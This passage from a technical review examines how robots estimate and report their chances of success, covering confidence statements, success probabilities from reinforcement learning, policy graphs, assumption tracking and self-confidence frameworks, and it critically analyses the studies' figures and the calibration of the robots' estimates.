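The robot is badly calibrated in both cases, but its confidence still separates the safer buildings from the more dangerous ones. Wang and colleagues suggest that people could learn a rule such as ignoring the robot when its confidence is below 75%. With these numbers, the rule would catch the 80% of gunmen whose conversation sounds suspicious. For the other 20%, the robot would report 98% confidence that the building was safe.

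Without the microphone, the robot would report 91% confidence in every building, whether or not there were gunmen inside, so the statement would be useless for deciding when to wear the gear. The same would happen if a single fault, such as a power failure, disabled both sensors and the robot kept treating their readings as good.

The companion paper contains a real example of an explanation with this weakness. It reports on 202 people and adds a version of the robot that described only the readings of its weapons sensor and camera. Its figures for the other versions match those above almost exactly, so the two papers evidently share participants and the companion is not an independent replication. People who worked with the faulty robot in this added version completed 43.0% of their missions and made 74.0% of their decisions correctly, about the same as with no explanation. The camera reported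 no gunmen whether or not there were any, so even someone who realised it was broken couldn't tell which buildings needed the gear, and wearing the gear every time would have been safe but slow.

Describing the sensor readings can help people find a faulty sensor. A person who reads that the camera detected nobody while the microphone picked up an unfriendly conversation can begin to suspect the camera. "I am 71% confident" doesn't indicate which sensor is at fault, so it can't help anyone repair the robot. Wang and colleagues found it concerning that people who got only confidence statements still felt they understood the robot's decisions, rating their understanding at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 3.66 among people who got only a verdict.

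The 2016 experiment didn't check whether this feeling was justified. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues (2018), in *Is It My looks?*, did, with 61 students at a US military school. Each student completed eight missions with different versions of a robot that was right about 12 of the 15 buildings in each town. After each mission, the students had to name the parts that needed repair:

| | Verdict only | With confidence statements |
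|---|---|---|
| Felt understanding (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 3.65 |
| Score for naming the faulty parts (0 to 1) | 0.414 | 0.275 |
| Trust in the robot's ability (1 to 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Recommendations followed | 89.3% | 78.9% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85.1% |

When the robot stated its confidence, students felt they understood it better but were worse at identifying what was wrong with it. Wang and colleagues suggest the percentage gave students enough to act on, so they stopped thinking about where the recommendation came from. Students who heard only a verdict had to work out for themselves when the robot was wrong.

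The 2018 results also show why the rate at which people follow a robot is a poor measure of trust calibration. Wang and colleagues point out that the 78.9% rate is close to the robot's 80% accuracy, but someone could follow exactly 80% of the recommendations while ignoring correct ones and following mistaken ones. When the robot stated its confidence, people followed it more often in the 2016 experiment and less often in the 2018 one, but they made better decisions both times. Applied to the 2018 averages, the earlier formula suggests that students ignored about two thirds of the robot's mistakes when it stated its confidence and almost none when it didn't.

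Half of the robots in that study also admitted each mistake and promised to update their algorithms after the mission. This had no significant overall effect on trust or decisions, perhaps because each robot worked on only one mission, so the students never saw it improve.

A robot that learned from its mistakes could give more accurate confidence statements. Wang and colleagues propose letting it lower its estimate of the camera's reliability each time the camera misses someone. In the illustrative example, a robot that had learned that its camera never detected anyone would respond to a suspicious conversation by reporting "dangerous" with 80% confidence, instead of "safe" with 71%. *My Actions Speak Louder Than Your Words* (2023) describes a later experiment with a robot that learned how accurate its sensors were and told people about each change to its decision algorithm. An update that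 named the camera would also tell the person which sensor was failing, which a percentage alone does not.

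## A robot that justifies each action by its chance of success

The scouting robot calculated its confidence from a model that its designers had written. A robot that learns by reinforcement usually has no such model. It tries actions, receives rewards and penalties, and comes to prefer the actions that led to more reward, so it has to estimate its chance of success from that experience. *Explainable robotic systems* (Cruz, Dazeley and colleagues, 2020) proposes three ways to make this estimate, so that a robot can justify an action to people who know nothing about machine learning.

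### What a Q-value leaves out

These robots learn a Q-value, $Q(s,a)$, for each action $a$ in each state $s$. The Q-value is the total reward the robot expects if it takes that action and then follows its policy, with later rewards counting for less. In the main test, a simulated humanoid learns to walk from room 0 to a table in room 5. Two symmetrical routes lead there through four middle rooms, each with an exit from which the robot can't return. The robot gains 1 point for reaching the table and loses 1 point for leaving through an exit. The discount factor $\gamma$ is 0.9 per step.

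Under these rules, a Q-value of 0.729 could mean that the robot is certain to reach the table three moves after this one, since $0.9^3 = 0.729$, or that it has an 86% chance of reaching the table on this move and a 14% chance of walking out of an exit. A listener can't tell which without knowing the rewards, the discount and the distance. Doubling every reward would double every Q-value without changing which action is best.

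### Counting, learning and converting

The simplest estimate is a count. The robot records how often it has taken action $a$ in state $s$ ($T_t$) and how many of those times the episode ended at the goal ($T_s$):

$$P_s = \frac{T_s}{T_t}$$

This method needs a small set of distinct states. Cruz and colleagues say its memory use grows with the number of states, actions and episodes, and with the length of the episodes. The algorithm they published should need much less memory, because it clears its list of moves at the start of each episode and keeps only two counts for each pair of state and action.

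A worse problem is that the count gives old episodes the same weight as recent ones. If a robot succeeds in 20 of its first 100 episodes and 190 of the next 200, it will report 70% when its current success rate is 95%.

The learning-based method keeps a second table beside the Q-values, with a success probability $\mathbb{P}(s,a)$ for each state and action. After every move, the robot updates it:

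$$\mathbb{P}(s,a) \leftarrow \mathbb{P}(s,a) + \alpha\,[\varphi + \mathbb{P}(s',a') - \mathbb{P}(s,a)]$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\varphi$ is 1 if the move completed the task and 0 otherwise. There is no discount, so the table estimates the probability that the policy in use will reach the goal. The table doubles the memory the robot needs, and a robot that works from camera images would need a second neural network.

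The learning rate $\alpha$ sets how far each update moves the estimate. At the 0.3 used in the experiments, a single move that leads straight to failure cuts an estimate of 90% to 63%. For a move that ends the episode, the estimate is about as noisy as an average of six attempts. (The published curves average 20 robots, which hides most of this noise.)

The third method, which Cruz and colleagues call introspection, needs no extra memory because it converts the Q-value itself. It assumes that a Q-value is the reward $R$ for completing the task, discounted $n$ times, so that $Q \approx R\gamma^n$. It solves this for the distance $n$ and rescales the result:

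$$n \approx \log_\gamma \frac{Q(s,a)}{R}, \qquad \hat{P}_s \approx (1-\sigma)\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\log_{10}\frac{Q(s,a)}{R} + 1\right)$$

$\sigma$ is the level of randomness in the robot's moves. The method sets any result below 0 to 0 and any above 1 to 1. For a Q-value of 0.621, with $R = 1$ and $\sigma = 0$, the logarithm is −0.207. Half of that is −0.103, and adding 1 gives 0.897, so the robot can report an 89.7% probability of reaching the table.

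### Where the converted figure stops being a probability

The conversion treats distance as if it were risk. With $\gamma = 0.9$, each further step lowers the figure by 2.3 percentage points, even if nothing can go wrong on the way. Real risk lowers it too little. These illustrative cases assume a reward of 1 for success and no penalty for failure:

| Situation | Q-value | Converted figure | Actual probability |
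|---|---|---|---|
| Certain success, 20 moves after this one | 0.122 | 54% | 100% |
| Certain success, 44 moves after this one | 0.010 | 0% | 100% |
| Success on this move half the time, otherwise failure | 0.5 | 85% | 50% |
| Success on this move one time in ten, otherwise failure | 0.1 | 50% | 10% |

The formula also fails if failure carries a 1-point penalty and is more likely than success, because the Q-value is then negative and has no logarithm. The factor $1-\sigma$ doesn't fix the formula either, because Q-values learned in a noisy environment already reflect the noise.

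The converted figure also ranks actions in the same order as their Q-values, so it can't show that the robot prefers speed to reliability. Suppose one action succeeds immediately 80% of the time and another always succeeds but takes five moves. Their Q-values are 0.8 and 0.656, so the robot prefers the risky action, and the formula gives that action 95% and the safe one 91%. A learned table of success probabilities would approach 80% and 100%, which would show the tradeoff. It would also show that the robot is wrong to say it chose an action "because" of its chance of success, since it chooses by Q-value and computes the success probability only for the explanation.

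Cruz and colleagues also used the conversion on a robot arm that sorts six objects onto two tables. The arm receives 0.4 points for each of the first five objects and 1 for the last, a total of 3. An error subtracts 1 point and ends the episode. If the arm places one object every three moves, the conversion would give 79% when it always finishes and 71% when it always misplaces the last object and so never completes the task.

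### How closely the estimates agreed

Cruz and colleagues took the counts as their baseline and measured how far the other estimates were from them over 300 episodes of training. As a control, they added random noise to the counts. Taking square roots of their mean squared errors gives typical differences in percentage points, across the three actions available in room 0:

| | Every move works as intended | 10% randomness in moves |
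|---|---|---|
| Learned table | 10 to 13 | 12 to 13 |
| Converted Q-value | 8 to 10 | 7 to 8 |
| Counts with added noise | 14 to 16 | 13 to 16 |

The converted Q-value came closest, but Cruz and colleagues shaped its formula to fit the curves of the other two methods, so some of the agreement results from that choice. For one action in the noisy version, the learned table was further from the counts than the control was. The estimates also correlated strongly with one another, but this is weak evidence because they all start low and rise as the robot learns.

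In the noisy version, the learned table's estimates settled slightly above those from the counts. Cruz and colleagues attribute this to the table's lack of discounting, but the counts aren't discounted either. A more likely reason is that the counts still include early failures.

The reported figures could be badly calibrated even in this small task, although they agree with the counts. When every move works as intended, a trained robot that always took its best action would reach the table every time, but the learned probabilities settled near 90%. The gap presumably comes from the robot's occasional exploratory moves, which its owner would normally switch off after training.

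Early in training, the estimates reflect which route the robot happened to practise more than the layout of the building, and so would any explanation based on them. After 50 episodes, the counts in one experiment gave a 48% chance of success for going left and 70% for going right, although the routes are symmetrical. In the noisy experiment, they gave 69% for left and 51% for right.

### What people thought of the explanations

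In *Evaluating Human-like Explanations for Robot Actions in Reinforcement Learning Scenarios*, Cruz, Young and colleagues (2022) asked people to rate such explanations. They recruited 228 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk and analysed the answers of 183, after excluding those who finished in under five minutes. Each person saw eight robot actions in four scenarios. For each action, they saw the situation before and after, then a question to the robot and its answer, which was randomly chosen to give either Q-values or success probabilities.

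Half of the answers were standalone, in the form "I moved to the right because it has a Q-value of 0.621". The others were counterfactual: they explained why the robot had not taken another action and gave the figures for both. The wording was the same in both versions apart from the figures and the words that named them:

| Scenario | Question | Q-value version | Probability version |
|---|---|---|---|
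| Island grid | Why east? | −0.411 | 65.6% |
| Island grid | Why not east? | East −0.998, south 0.181 | East 0%, south 73.6% |
| Simulated rooms | Why right? | 0.621 | 89.7% |
| Simulated rooms | Why not right? | Right −1, straight 1 | Right 0%, straight 100% |
| Sorting arm | Why right? | 0.237 | 55.1% |
| Sorting arm | Why not left? | Left 0.161, grab 0.465 | Left 38.4%, grab 60.8% |
| Real robot on video | Why straight? | 1 | 100% |
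| Real robot on video | Why not right? | Right 0.621, left 0.744 | Right 89.7%, left 95.8% |

People rated each answer from 0 (not at all useful) to 10 (extremely useful). These are the average ratings, with standard deviations in brackets, from the 84 people who put their knowledge of machine learning at 0 to 2 out of 10 and the 22 who put it at 8 to 10:

| | Q-values | Success probabilities |
|---|---|---|
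| Non-experts, all answers | 1.94 (2.49) | 7.56 (2.80) |
| Non-experts, standalone | 1.38 (2.15) | 7.25 (2.93) |
| Non-experts, counterfactual | 2.50 (2.68) | 7.88 (2.63) |
| Experts, all answers | 7.33 (2.06) | 8.36 (1.18) |
| Experts, standalone | 7.41 (2.06) | 8.58 (1.16) |
| Experts, counterfactual | 7.26 (2.08) | 8.15 (1.17) |

Non-experts clearly preferred the probabilities, rating them 5.6 points higher on average. The paper's significance tests compare each average with the midpoint of 5 instead of comparing the two kinds of answer, but the gap is large enough to be convincing without a direct test. The paper also reports that non-experts' ratings varied less for probabilities, but its own figures for that group show more variation (2.80 against 2.49).

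Non-experts' preference for counterfactual answers is much less certain. The gap is only 0.6 points for probabilities, and the paper doesn't test it. The standalone and counterfactual answers also explained different actions and used different figures, so the form of the answer may not be the cause of the gap.

The Q-value was a weak comparison, since it means nothing to most people. A plain reason such as "this is the shortest way to the table" would have been a stronger one. Participants also had nothing to decide, because they had already seen the result of the action. Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that participants didn't perform the tasks, and they leave trust and comprehension to later work. People can also feel better informed without being so, as happened with the scouting robot.

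Participants' ratings reveal little about the accuracy of the probabilities, because participants had no way to notice that two of them didn't match the formula. A Q-value of 0.744 converts to 93.6%, but participants read 95.8%. For the sorting arm, 0.237 out of a total reward of 3 converts to 44.9%, but the printed figure is 55.1%. That is exactly the amount the formula subtracts from 100%, so somebody may have left out the subtraction. A better test would stop the robot halfway, show participants its stated probability, and ask whether to let it continue.

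### A failure probability for each part of the policy

One project did test whether people could predict a learned policy. *CAPS* (McCalmone, Le and colleagues, 2022) summarises a policy as a graph that a person can read before the robot acts. The program records up to 500 steps of behaviour, groups similar states into nodes, and labels the nodes with phrases the user supplies. Arrows show the actions and the probability that each leads to the next node.

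The test used a simulated car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it has to swing back and forth to build up speed. The researchers asked 120 people recruited online which node matched a picture of the car, then what the car would do next. With the CAPS graph, 70% of responses got both right, compared with 16% for the best rival graph. (The 80% and 10% in the paper's abstract come from the 20 longest responses for each graph.) Without any graph, only 3% predicted the next action.

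The graphs in that test contained no failure probabilities. In *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*, Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) gave each node a failure probability and an expected number of steps to the goal. In the car example, the node "High up on the left slope and Moving left slowly" has a failure probability of 0% and an expected 47 steps to the goal. A neural network trained on about 100,000 samples estimates the probability of failure within a set number of steps from each state, and each node shows the average over its states.

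Because each node shows the average risk of its states, it can hide a dangerous one. If nine states have no risk and one has a 60% risk, the node shows 6%, which greatly understates the risk when the robot is in the dangerous state. Users can also ask what would happen if the robot took a different action at a critical node. After three such questions, at least 68.2% of users felt more confident that they understood the robot, but this result, unlike the prediction test, doesn't show whether they understood it correctly.

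### The likelihood that would change the robot's mind

Stein (2021), in *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, uses probabilities that do determine what the robot does. The robot looks for a goal in a building it has only partly seen. For each boundary between seen and unseen space, a neural network estimates from a camera image the likelihood $P_S$ that the goal lies beyond it, the expected cost $R_S$ of reaching the goal if so, and the expected cost $R_E$ of exploring a dead end if not. The expected cost of trying a boundary is

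$$D + P_S R_S + (1-P_S)\,(R_E + \text{cost of the best remaining option}),$$

where $D$ is the distance to it.

Suppose the robot stands at a doorway, so $D$ is 0. The goal is 10 metres beyond the doorway with likelihood 0.7. If the doorway is a dead end, the robot loses 30 metres and then takes a corridor that is certain to reach the goal in 40. The expected distance through the doorway is 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (30 + 40) = 28 metres, so the robot prefers it to the corridor. The two expected distances are equal at a likelihood of 0.5. An explanation in Stein's style would tell the operator that the robot would take the corridor if the doorway's likelihood fell from 70% to below 50%. An operator who knows that the door leads to a storeroom can use that threshold immediately to judge that the robot should take the corridor.

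Real cases have many boundaries, with three estimates each. Stein's program adjusts the neural network step by step until the robot prefers the action that the person asked about, then uses templates to report the few changes that mattered most. He tested whether accepting these changes would correct bad behaviour in 50 simulated trials where the robot had done especially badly. An oracle that knew the whole map took the person's place. The corrections succeeded in 37 trials with four estimates per explanation and in 43 with all the estimates. With four estimates, the average distance fell from 124 to 94, but a simple planner with no learning needed only 85.

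The study had no human participants. Stein also warns that the likelihoods may be misleading. A robot may plan better if it overestimates the chance that a doorway leads to the goal, because it then misses fewer routes. The threshold would still describe the robot's decision correctly, but the 70% would be a poor estimate of the chance that the doorway leads to the goal.

### Estimates and guarantees for learned policies

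Later work has applied success probabilities to longer missions and tried to provide guarantees for them. *Explaining Agent's Decision-making in a Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Scenario* (2022) divides a space mission into subtasks and estimates a probability for each. Moving down from one position always got the agent out of a zone of black holes, so the action scored 100% for that subtask. No action scored 100% for the whole mission of returning home, so an agent reporting "100%" would have to name the subtask.

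Engineers who have a model of the environment don't have to estimate the probability from training. *Co-Activation Graph Analysis of Safety-Verified and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025) describes a method that queries a trained network for its action in every state the policy can reach, then uses the model checker Storm to compute the exact probability for a safety property. For policies that choose their actions at random, *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) groups states together and computes an upper bound on the probability of failure. The bound can be too high, but within the model the true probability can't exceed it.

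Le, Shefin and colleagues (2025) apply model checking to a CAPS graph in *Verification-Guided Falsification for Safe RL via Explainable Abstraction and Risk-Aware Exploration*. They point out that the result is only as good as the graph and the recorded behaviour it was built from. A model checker can't find a failure that begins in a state missing from the recordings, so they add a search that steers the robot towards risky situations before deployment.

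## Robots that answer "Can you do this?" before, during and after a task

The people who rated the walking and sorting robots' explanations had already seen what each robot did. An operator usually needs the probability before giving the order, and may want a new one halfway through the job. *Can You Do This?* (Frasca, Thielstrom and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that answers questions about this probability in ordinary English. The demonstration used a Nao, a small humanoid, running DIARC, a control architecture that links a robot's goals and actions to language.

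In the demonstration, an instructor asked the Nao about a short dance:

| When | Question | Answer | Source of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | Do you know how to dance? | Yes | A stored action whose result is "danced" |
| Before | How do you dance? | A list of seven movements | The steps of that action |
| Before | What is the probability that you can dance? | 0.9 | A number stored with the action |
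| Paused midway | What are the current, previous and next steps? | Looking right, left and forward | A record of finished and pending steps |
| After | What is the probability that you can dance? | 0.91667 | The stored number, updated |

DIARC stores each action as a script. The script for the dance gives the conditions for starting (arms down, head straight), a condition that must hold throughout (standing), the steps, the result and a success probability. When someone asks about a goal, the program looks for a script with a matching result and finds the probability in one of three ways:

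1. If the script has a stored success probability, the robot reports it.
2. If the action is new, the program multiplies the success probabilities of its steps.
3. If the new action is a single basic movement with no steps, the program assumes 0.5.

The researchers set the initial 0.9 themselves. Frasca and colleagues don't give the rule that raised it to 0.91667, but the result fits a rule that counts the initial 0.9 as five earlier attempts and then adds one success, since (0.9 × 5 + 1)/6 = 0.91667. Under that rule, a failed dance would have lowered it to 0.75. Nine successes in ten attempts, followed by two more successes, would also give 0.91667. An operator who hears five decimal places would probably assume the robot had danced far more often than that.

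The default of 0.5 for each untried movement can make the program's estimate for a whole task much too low, because the program multiplies the probabilities of the movements. A new dance made of seven untried movements would get a probability of $0.5^7$, or 0.8%, even if each movement were easy.

During the pause, the robot would still have reported 0.9, because the program did not yet exclude completed steps. If all seven steps are equally reliable, each succeeds with probability 0.985, and the chance of completing the last four is 0.94. The difference would matter more to a rescue team whose robot had just crossed an unstable floor and had only easy ground left. After the dance, the robot's answer was its chance of completing the next one. The program could not yet explain how the last dance had gone or why an attempt had failed.

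### Simulating a task before doing it

Frasca and Scheutz extended this work in 2022 with *A Framework for Robot Self-Assessment of Expected Task Performance*. The framework simulates the whole task by sampling from distributions of how each action performs. It uses the simulated runs to estimate the likelihood of success, the most probable point of failure and the expected time.

Some illustrative numbers for fetching a screw show what this adds to a single probability:

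| Step | Success probability | Time | Share of all runs that fail here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the table | 0.98 | 20 s | 2.0% |
| Find the screw | 0.95 | 5 s | 4.9% |
| Grasp the screw | 0.90 | 10 s, or 40 s one time in five | 9.3% |

The product of the three probabilities is 0.838. The robot is most likely to fail at the grasp, which accounts for 57% of the failed runs, so an operator who wants to help should watch that step. A successful run takes 41 seconds on average.

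When the robot reports "84%" and "41 seconds", its chance of finishing within a minute is only 67%, because one grasp in five takes 40 seconds and pushes the total to 65 seconds. An operator who hears only the first two figures might think the chance is 84%. The simulated runs contain the correct figure, but the operator gets it only by including the deadline in the question.

Multiplying the steps' probabilities gives the right answer if each one is the step's success rate after the earlier steps of the same plan have succeeded. But the program multiplies mainly when the task is new, so the rates have to come from other tasks. Suppose the robot finds the screw by pushing other parts aside and leaves them in the gripper's way. If grasping then works only 60% of the time, the probability for the whole task is 0.56, but the program still reports 0.84.

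Dependence between steps can also make the product too low. Suppose a robot has to lift a box, carry it and set it down, and its gripper jams on one day in ten. Every step fails on those days and works on all others. Each step tested separately has a success rate of 0.9, so the product is 0.729, but the true probability of completing the task is 0.9 because the steps fail together. Once the robot has lifted the box, success is certain, but the product for the remaining two steps is 0.81. Sampling would not correct the error if the program drew each step's outcome independently, because the success rate across simulated runs would still converge on 0.729.

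### One failed grasp and a new set of probabilities

Thierauf, Law and colleagues (2024), in *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices*, also multiply the steps' success probabilities, which assumes the steps are independent. They describe this assumption as an approximation that keeps the problem tractable. They reduce the error by keeping separate statistics for different contexts, such as normal operation and a jammed gripper. The program compares the outcomes of the robot's last few actions (three in the demonstrations) with the statistics for each context, and switches to the context in which those outcomes are most probable.

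The robot was a Fetch, a wheeled robot with one arm, which collected parts for an assembly task. In one demonstration, it gave a probability of 1.0 for driving to the small gear and 0.99 for grabbing the top of a gearbox. The robot then failed to grasp a screw because a plastic piece stopped its gripper from closing. When asked again, it still gave 1.0 for driving to the gear, but 0.0 for grabbing the gearbox top, which it hadn't tried since the jam. If the robot had only stored a single number for each action, it would have had to try grabbing the gearbox top again before that number could change.

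The contexts also affect what the robot does. In normal operation it had a better chance of fetching a small gear (0.83) than a large one (0.77), so it picked the small one when told to pick a gear. When the gripper could close only part of the way, the robot picked the large one. When it couldn't pick up a caddy (a tray for the parts), it offered to scoop the caddy up instead.

Thierauf and colleagues' program has to choose one context, even if the evidence is unclear. If recent outcomes indicated a 70% chance that the gripper was jammed, the program would select the jammed context and report a 0% chance of grabbing the gearbox top. Averaging over both possibilities, as the scouting robot did with its beliefs about a building, would give 30%. The demonstrations also used only faults that the robot had statistics for. With an unfamiliar fault, the program might apply the statistics of whichever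 known context looked most similar.

To find out whether people prefer a robot of this kind, Thierauf and colleagues showed 20 people videos of five versions of the Fetch, each told to pick up the caddy with a jammed gripper. After each video, participants answered six questions about their willingness to rely on the robot:

| The robot's response | Average trust (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Fails without comment | 2.33 |
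| Fails, then reports that it cannot pick up the caddy | 2.73 |
| Fails, then explains that its gripper is jammed | 3.82 |
| Reports beforehand that it doesn't think it can pick up, and scoops when told to | 4.01 |
| Reports this beforehand and scoops without being told | 4.53 |

Participants trusted each of the last three versions significantly more than either of the first two. Trust did not differ significantly among the last three, but 20 participants are too few to show that these versions were equally trusted. The last version also ranked first for ease of operation, proactivity, interaction and understanding.

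In the last two videos the robot got the caddy, so participants may have trusted it more because it succeeded. Success can't explain the higher trust in the third video, where the robot failed but gave a reason. The study supports giving reasons and offering alternatives, but none of the five videos included a numerical probability, so the results don't show whether an operator can use an answer like "0.83".

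### Checking the assumptions behind the estimate

A success rate from past tasks is a good guide only while conditions stay the same. In another demonstration by Thierauf and colleagues, somebody cut the power to the robot's motors. When asked about driving to the screw, the robot reported a probability of 1.0. Its answers changed only after it had failed at two more commands.

In *Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment Using Assumption-Alignment Tracking*, Cao, Gautam and colleagues try to detect such problems sooner. The designers list the assumptions behind the robot's decision-making software, such as that the camera image has little noise, that nothing else in the room moves, and that the wheels drive straight. They write alignment checkers, small programs that each test whether an assumption currently holds, for as many of these assumptions as they can. They also add a few progress checkers,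 which measure results such as average speed or the share of the distance covered. These can reveal problems that no alignment checker covers.

The method turns the checkers' readings into a probability by comparing them with earlier runs:

1. It smooths the alignment readings over time, so that one odd reading has less effect.
2. It searches the earlier runs for the $k$ moments with the most similar readings.
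3. For each of these moments, it looks up the ratio $\eta$ of the time the robot still needed to the time its planner had predicted.
4. It applies each ratio to the current prediction $C$ of the remaining time. If $t$ is the time already spent, match $n$ gives a finishing time of $t + C\,\eta_n$.
5. It adds up the weights $w_n$ of the matches that finish by the deadline $T$, with closer matches weighing more:

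$$P(\text{success}) = \sum_{n\,:\; t + C\eta_n \,\le\, T} w_n$$

Suppose a robot has been driving for 60 seconds, its planner predicts another 100, and the deadline is 220 seconds after the start. The robot finds five past moments at which its checkers gave similar readings, and weights them equally. The ratios of actual to predicted remaining time at those moments were 1.1, 1.3, 1.5, 1.8 and 2.5, which give finishing times of 170, 190, 210, 240 and 310 seconds. Three of the five meet the deadline, so the robot reports a 60% chance of finishing in time.

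Cao and colleagues tested the method on three tasks:

| Task | Runs for training | Runs for testing | Goal event |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robot drives to its charger | 82, in two mazes | 82, in two other mazes | Arrival within a limit of 60 to 300 seconds, depending on the maze |
| Simulated robot crosses a grid with unreliable moves | 1,650, with at most one wrong assumption | 1,500, with two wrong assumptions | Arrival within limits on steps and collisions |
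| Sawyer robot arm arranges nine real blocks | 30 | 30 | Completion within 300 seconds |

In all three tasks, the probabilities separated successful runs from failed ones well by the halfway point. This happened much earlier for the charger and the blocks, where an overhead camera let the checkers examine the whole scene at once. The robot on the grid sensed only its surroundings and had to move before it could discover a wrong assumption. Alignment checkers gave better predictions early in a run than progress checkers, which need some results to measure.

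Further runs in which conditions changed midway show where each type of checker fails. When the researchers added noise to the camera image after 60 seconds, the prediction based on alignment checkers dropped at once, while the one based on progress stayed high for a long time because the robot had started well. When they instead damaged a wheel more severely than in any training run, the alignment checkers detected the violation, but the method still predicted success because its records contained no similar moments from which to estimate the effect of such damage.

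In a test with the real arm, a person moved each block away just before the arm could grasp it. The checker that tests whether the world is stationary malfunctioned, and with only the alignment checkers, the method predicted success. With progress checkers as well, it predicted failure within 30 to 40 seconds. The person stopped after a minute, and the arm then finished in time.

Assumption tracking therefore answers the objection only in part. Its estimate can still be accurate when an assumption fails, but only if the checkers cover the fault and the training runs include something like it. It also requires a lot of extra code. For the charger task, the software that drove the robot took about 1,100 lines, and the self-assessment took more than 2,700. Cao and colleagues found that checkers for the sensors alone did nearly as well in that task, but they don't expect the same subset to work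 for every robot.

### A second model that judges the first

The tests above measured discrimination. In *Improving Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment via Meta-Assessment*, Cao, Crandall and Goodrich also measured calibration and found that the arm's probabilities were off by an average of 24 percentage points.

They trained a second model to estimate whether the first model's prediction of success or failure is correct. It uses four inputs: how far the current readings are from their closest matches, how strongly the first model favours its prediction, how much of the predicted total time has passed, and how much of the task is complete. The first input addresses the damaged-wheel problem, because a large distance means the robot has little experience of the current conditions.

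| | Charger: calibration error | Charger: AUROC | Arm: calibration error | Arm: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 9.2% | 0.916 | 24.4% | 0.774 |
| First model with more training data | 3.9% | 0.985 | 17.1% | 0.886 |
| First model after Platt calibration | 0.7% | 0.911 | 1.8% | 0.774 |
| Second model | 0.7% | 0.939 | 2.6% | 0.948 |

Platt calibration is a standard correction that fits a curve from stated probabilities to outcomes. It removed most of the calibration error, but it can't improve discrimination because it doesn't change how the runs rank by probability.

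The second model's scores are for a different event, so they aren't directly comparable with the others, even though it seems to improve both. The first three rows show how well a model predicts whether the robot will succeed, and the last row shows how well the second model predicts whether the first is right. An AUROC of 0.948 for the arm means the second model is good at telling the first model's correct predictions from its mistakes, not that the system separates successful runs from failed ones that well.

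The two models can also give an operator conflicting numbers. If the first reports a 70% chance of success and the second gives that prediction a 55% chance of being correct, the second model's estimate of success is 55%. If the first predicts failure and the second gives that prediction a 90% chance of being correct, the second model's estimate of success is 10%. Cao and colleagues leave combining the models to future work. Until somebody tests a combination, the second model is probably most useful as a warning not to rely on the first.

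The scores may also be too favourable. The arm's scores come from 5,612 moments, many from the same runs, and the paper doesn't specify whether moments from one run could appear in both the training and test data.

### What would raise the probability

An operator who hears that the robot has a 5% chance of success will want to know what to fix. *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* (2024), by Cao, Crandall and Goodrich, uses three templates to provide this information. One lists the violated assumptions, another gives the probability of success and says whether the robot is therefore likely to succeed or fail, and the third gives what the probability would be if a particular assumption changed.

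In the example, a simulated robot arranges blocks on a table. About six seconds into one run, it reported a success probability of about 0.05, which would have been 0.75 if the assumption "setup grippable" had held. Around the eleventh second that assumption held, and the reported probability was about 0.75. According to the explanation, the next assumption to restore was then "scatter reachable", and restoring it would have raised the probability to 0.90.

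To get the 0.75, the program changes one checker's reading and runs the prediction again. This shows how the prediction depends on that reading, but a repair may not have the same effect. In the charger task, camera noise often made the robot's software register a fault in the wheels as well. Changing the wheel reading to "normal" might raise the predicted probability considerably, but an operator who replaced the wheels as a result would gain nothing, because the camera would still be faulty. The template would be safer if designers used it only for assumptions whose violation causes failure, not for those whose violation is a symptom of another fault.

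The prediction model behind these explanations had a calibration error of 8.6% and an AUROC of 0.916 in a test drawn from 19 runs. The researchers judged the explanations themselves and didn't test them with users. They acknowledge that they already knew what labels such as "hasPossession" meant, and that other people would need the labels turned into sentences.

### Accurate, clear and understood

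*Metrics for Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment and Communication of Proficiency in Human-Robot Teams* (Norton, Admoni and colleagues, 2022) offers a common framework for measuring how robots assess their own proficiency and communicate it before, during and after a task. The metrics for self-assessment include the gap between predicted and actual completion time, and whether a model's uncertainty matches its performance. Researchers can compute both from a robot's records without asking anyone what they understood.

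For an operator, it helps to test three things separately, since each can go wrong when the others are fine:

| What to test | How to test it | An example of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Is the estimate accurate? | Compare the reported probabilities and times with what happened | The Fetch reports 1.0 for driving while its motors have no power |
| Is the message clear? | Ask the listener to restate the event and the number | A listener can't tell what "hasPossession" refers to |
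| Does the listener understand it correctly? | Ask the listener what the robot will do next, or which repair would help | A listener takes the Nao's 0.9 in mid-dance as the chance of finishing the remaining steps |

Cao and colleagues tested the accuracy of their estimates thoroughly, but without operators. Thierauf and colleagues asked people how much they trusted the robot, but didn't compare its probabilities with how often it succeeded. They also had participants rank the five robots on "understanding", but didn't ask them which tasks a robot with a jammed gripper could still do.

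## Self-confidence reports for operators who choose between autonomy and manual control

A robot that reports an 84% chance of finishing a task gives every operator the same number, although operators differ in what they count as a good result. One may accept a late delivery as long as the robot comes back, while another may need it on time because a patient is waiting. Factorized Machine Self-Confidence (FaMSeC) scores a robot's expected results against a standard the operator sets and reports the score as a word such as "good" or "bad".

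Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2018), in *Factorized Machine Self-Confidence for Decision-Making Agents*, define self-confidence as a system's perceived ability to achieve its goals after it accounts for uncertainty about the world, its own state and its own reasoning. In an earlier approach by Hutchins and colleagues, human experts wrote the confidence levels in by hand. FaMSeC, which Matthew Aitken and colleagues at the University of Colorado introduced in 2016, computes them. The fullest account of it, by Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, revised in 2025, has five factors:

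- Alignment with user intent: has the system turned the operator's wishes into the right task and rewards?
- Model and data validity: do the model's predictions match what the robot observes?
- Solver quality: is the method that computes the policy good enough for this task?
- Outcome assessment: will the policy's likely results meet the operator's standard?
- Historical performance and experience: how did earlier attempts at similar tasks go, whether by this robot or by others?

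Israelsen and colleagues give detailed methods for solver quality and outcome assessment. The other three factors are mostly proposals, as is the overall score. For that score, they suggest either using the lowest of the five factor scores or simply listing all five.

### From simulated runs to a word

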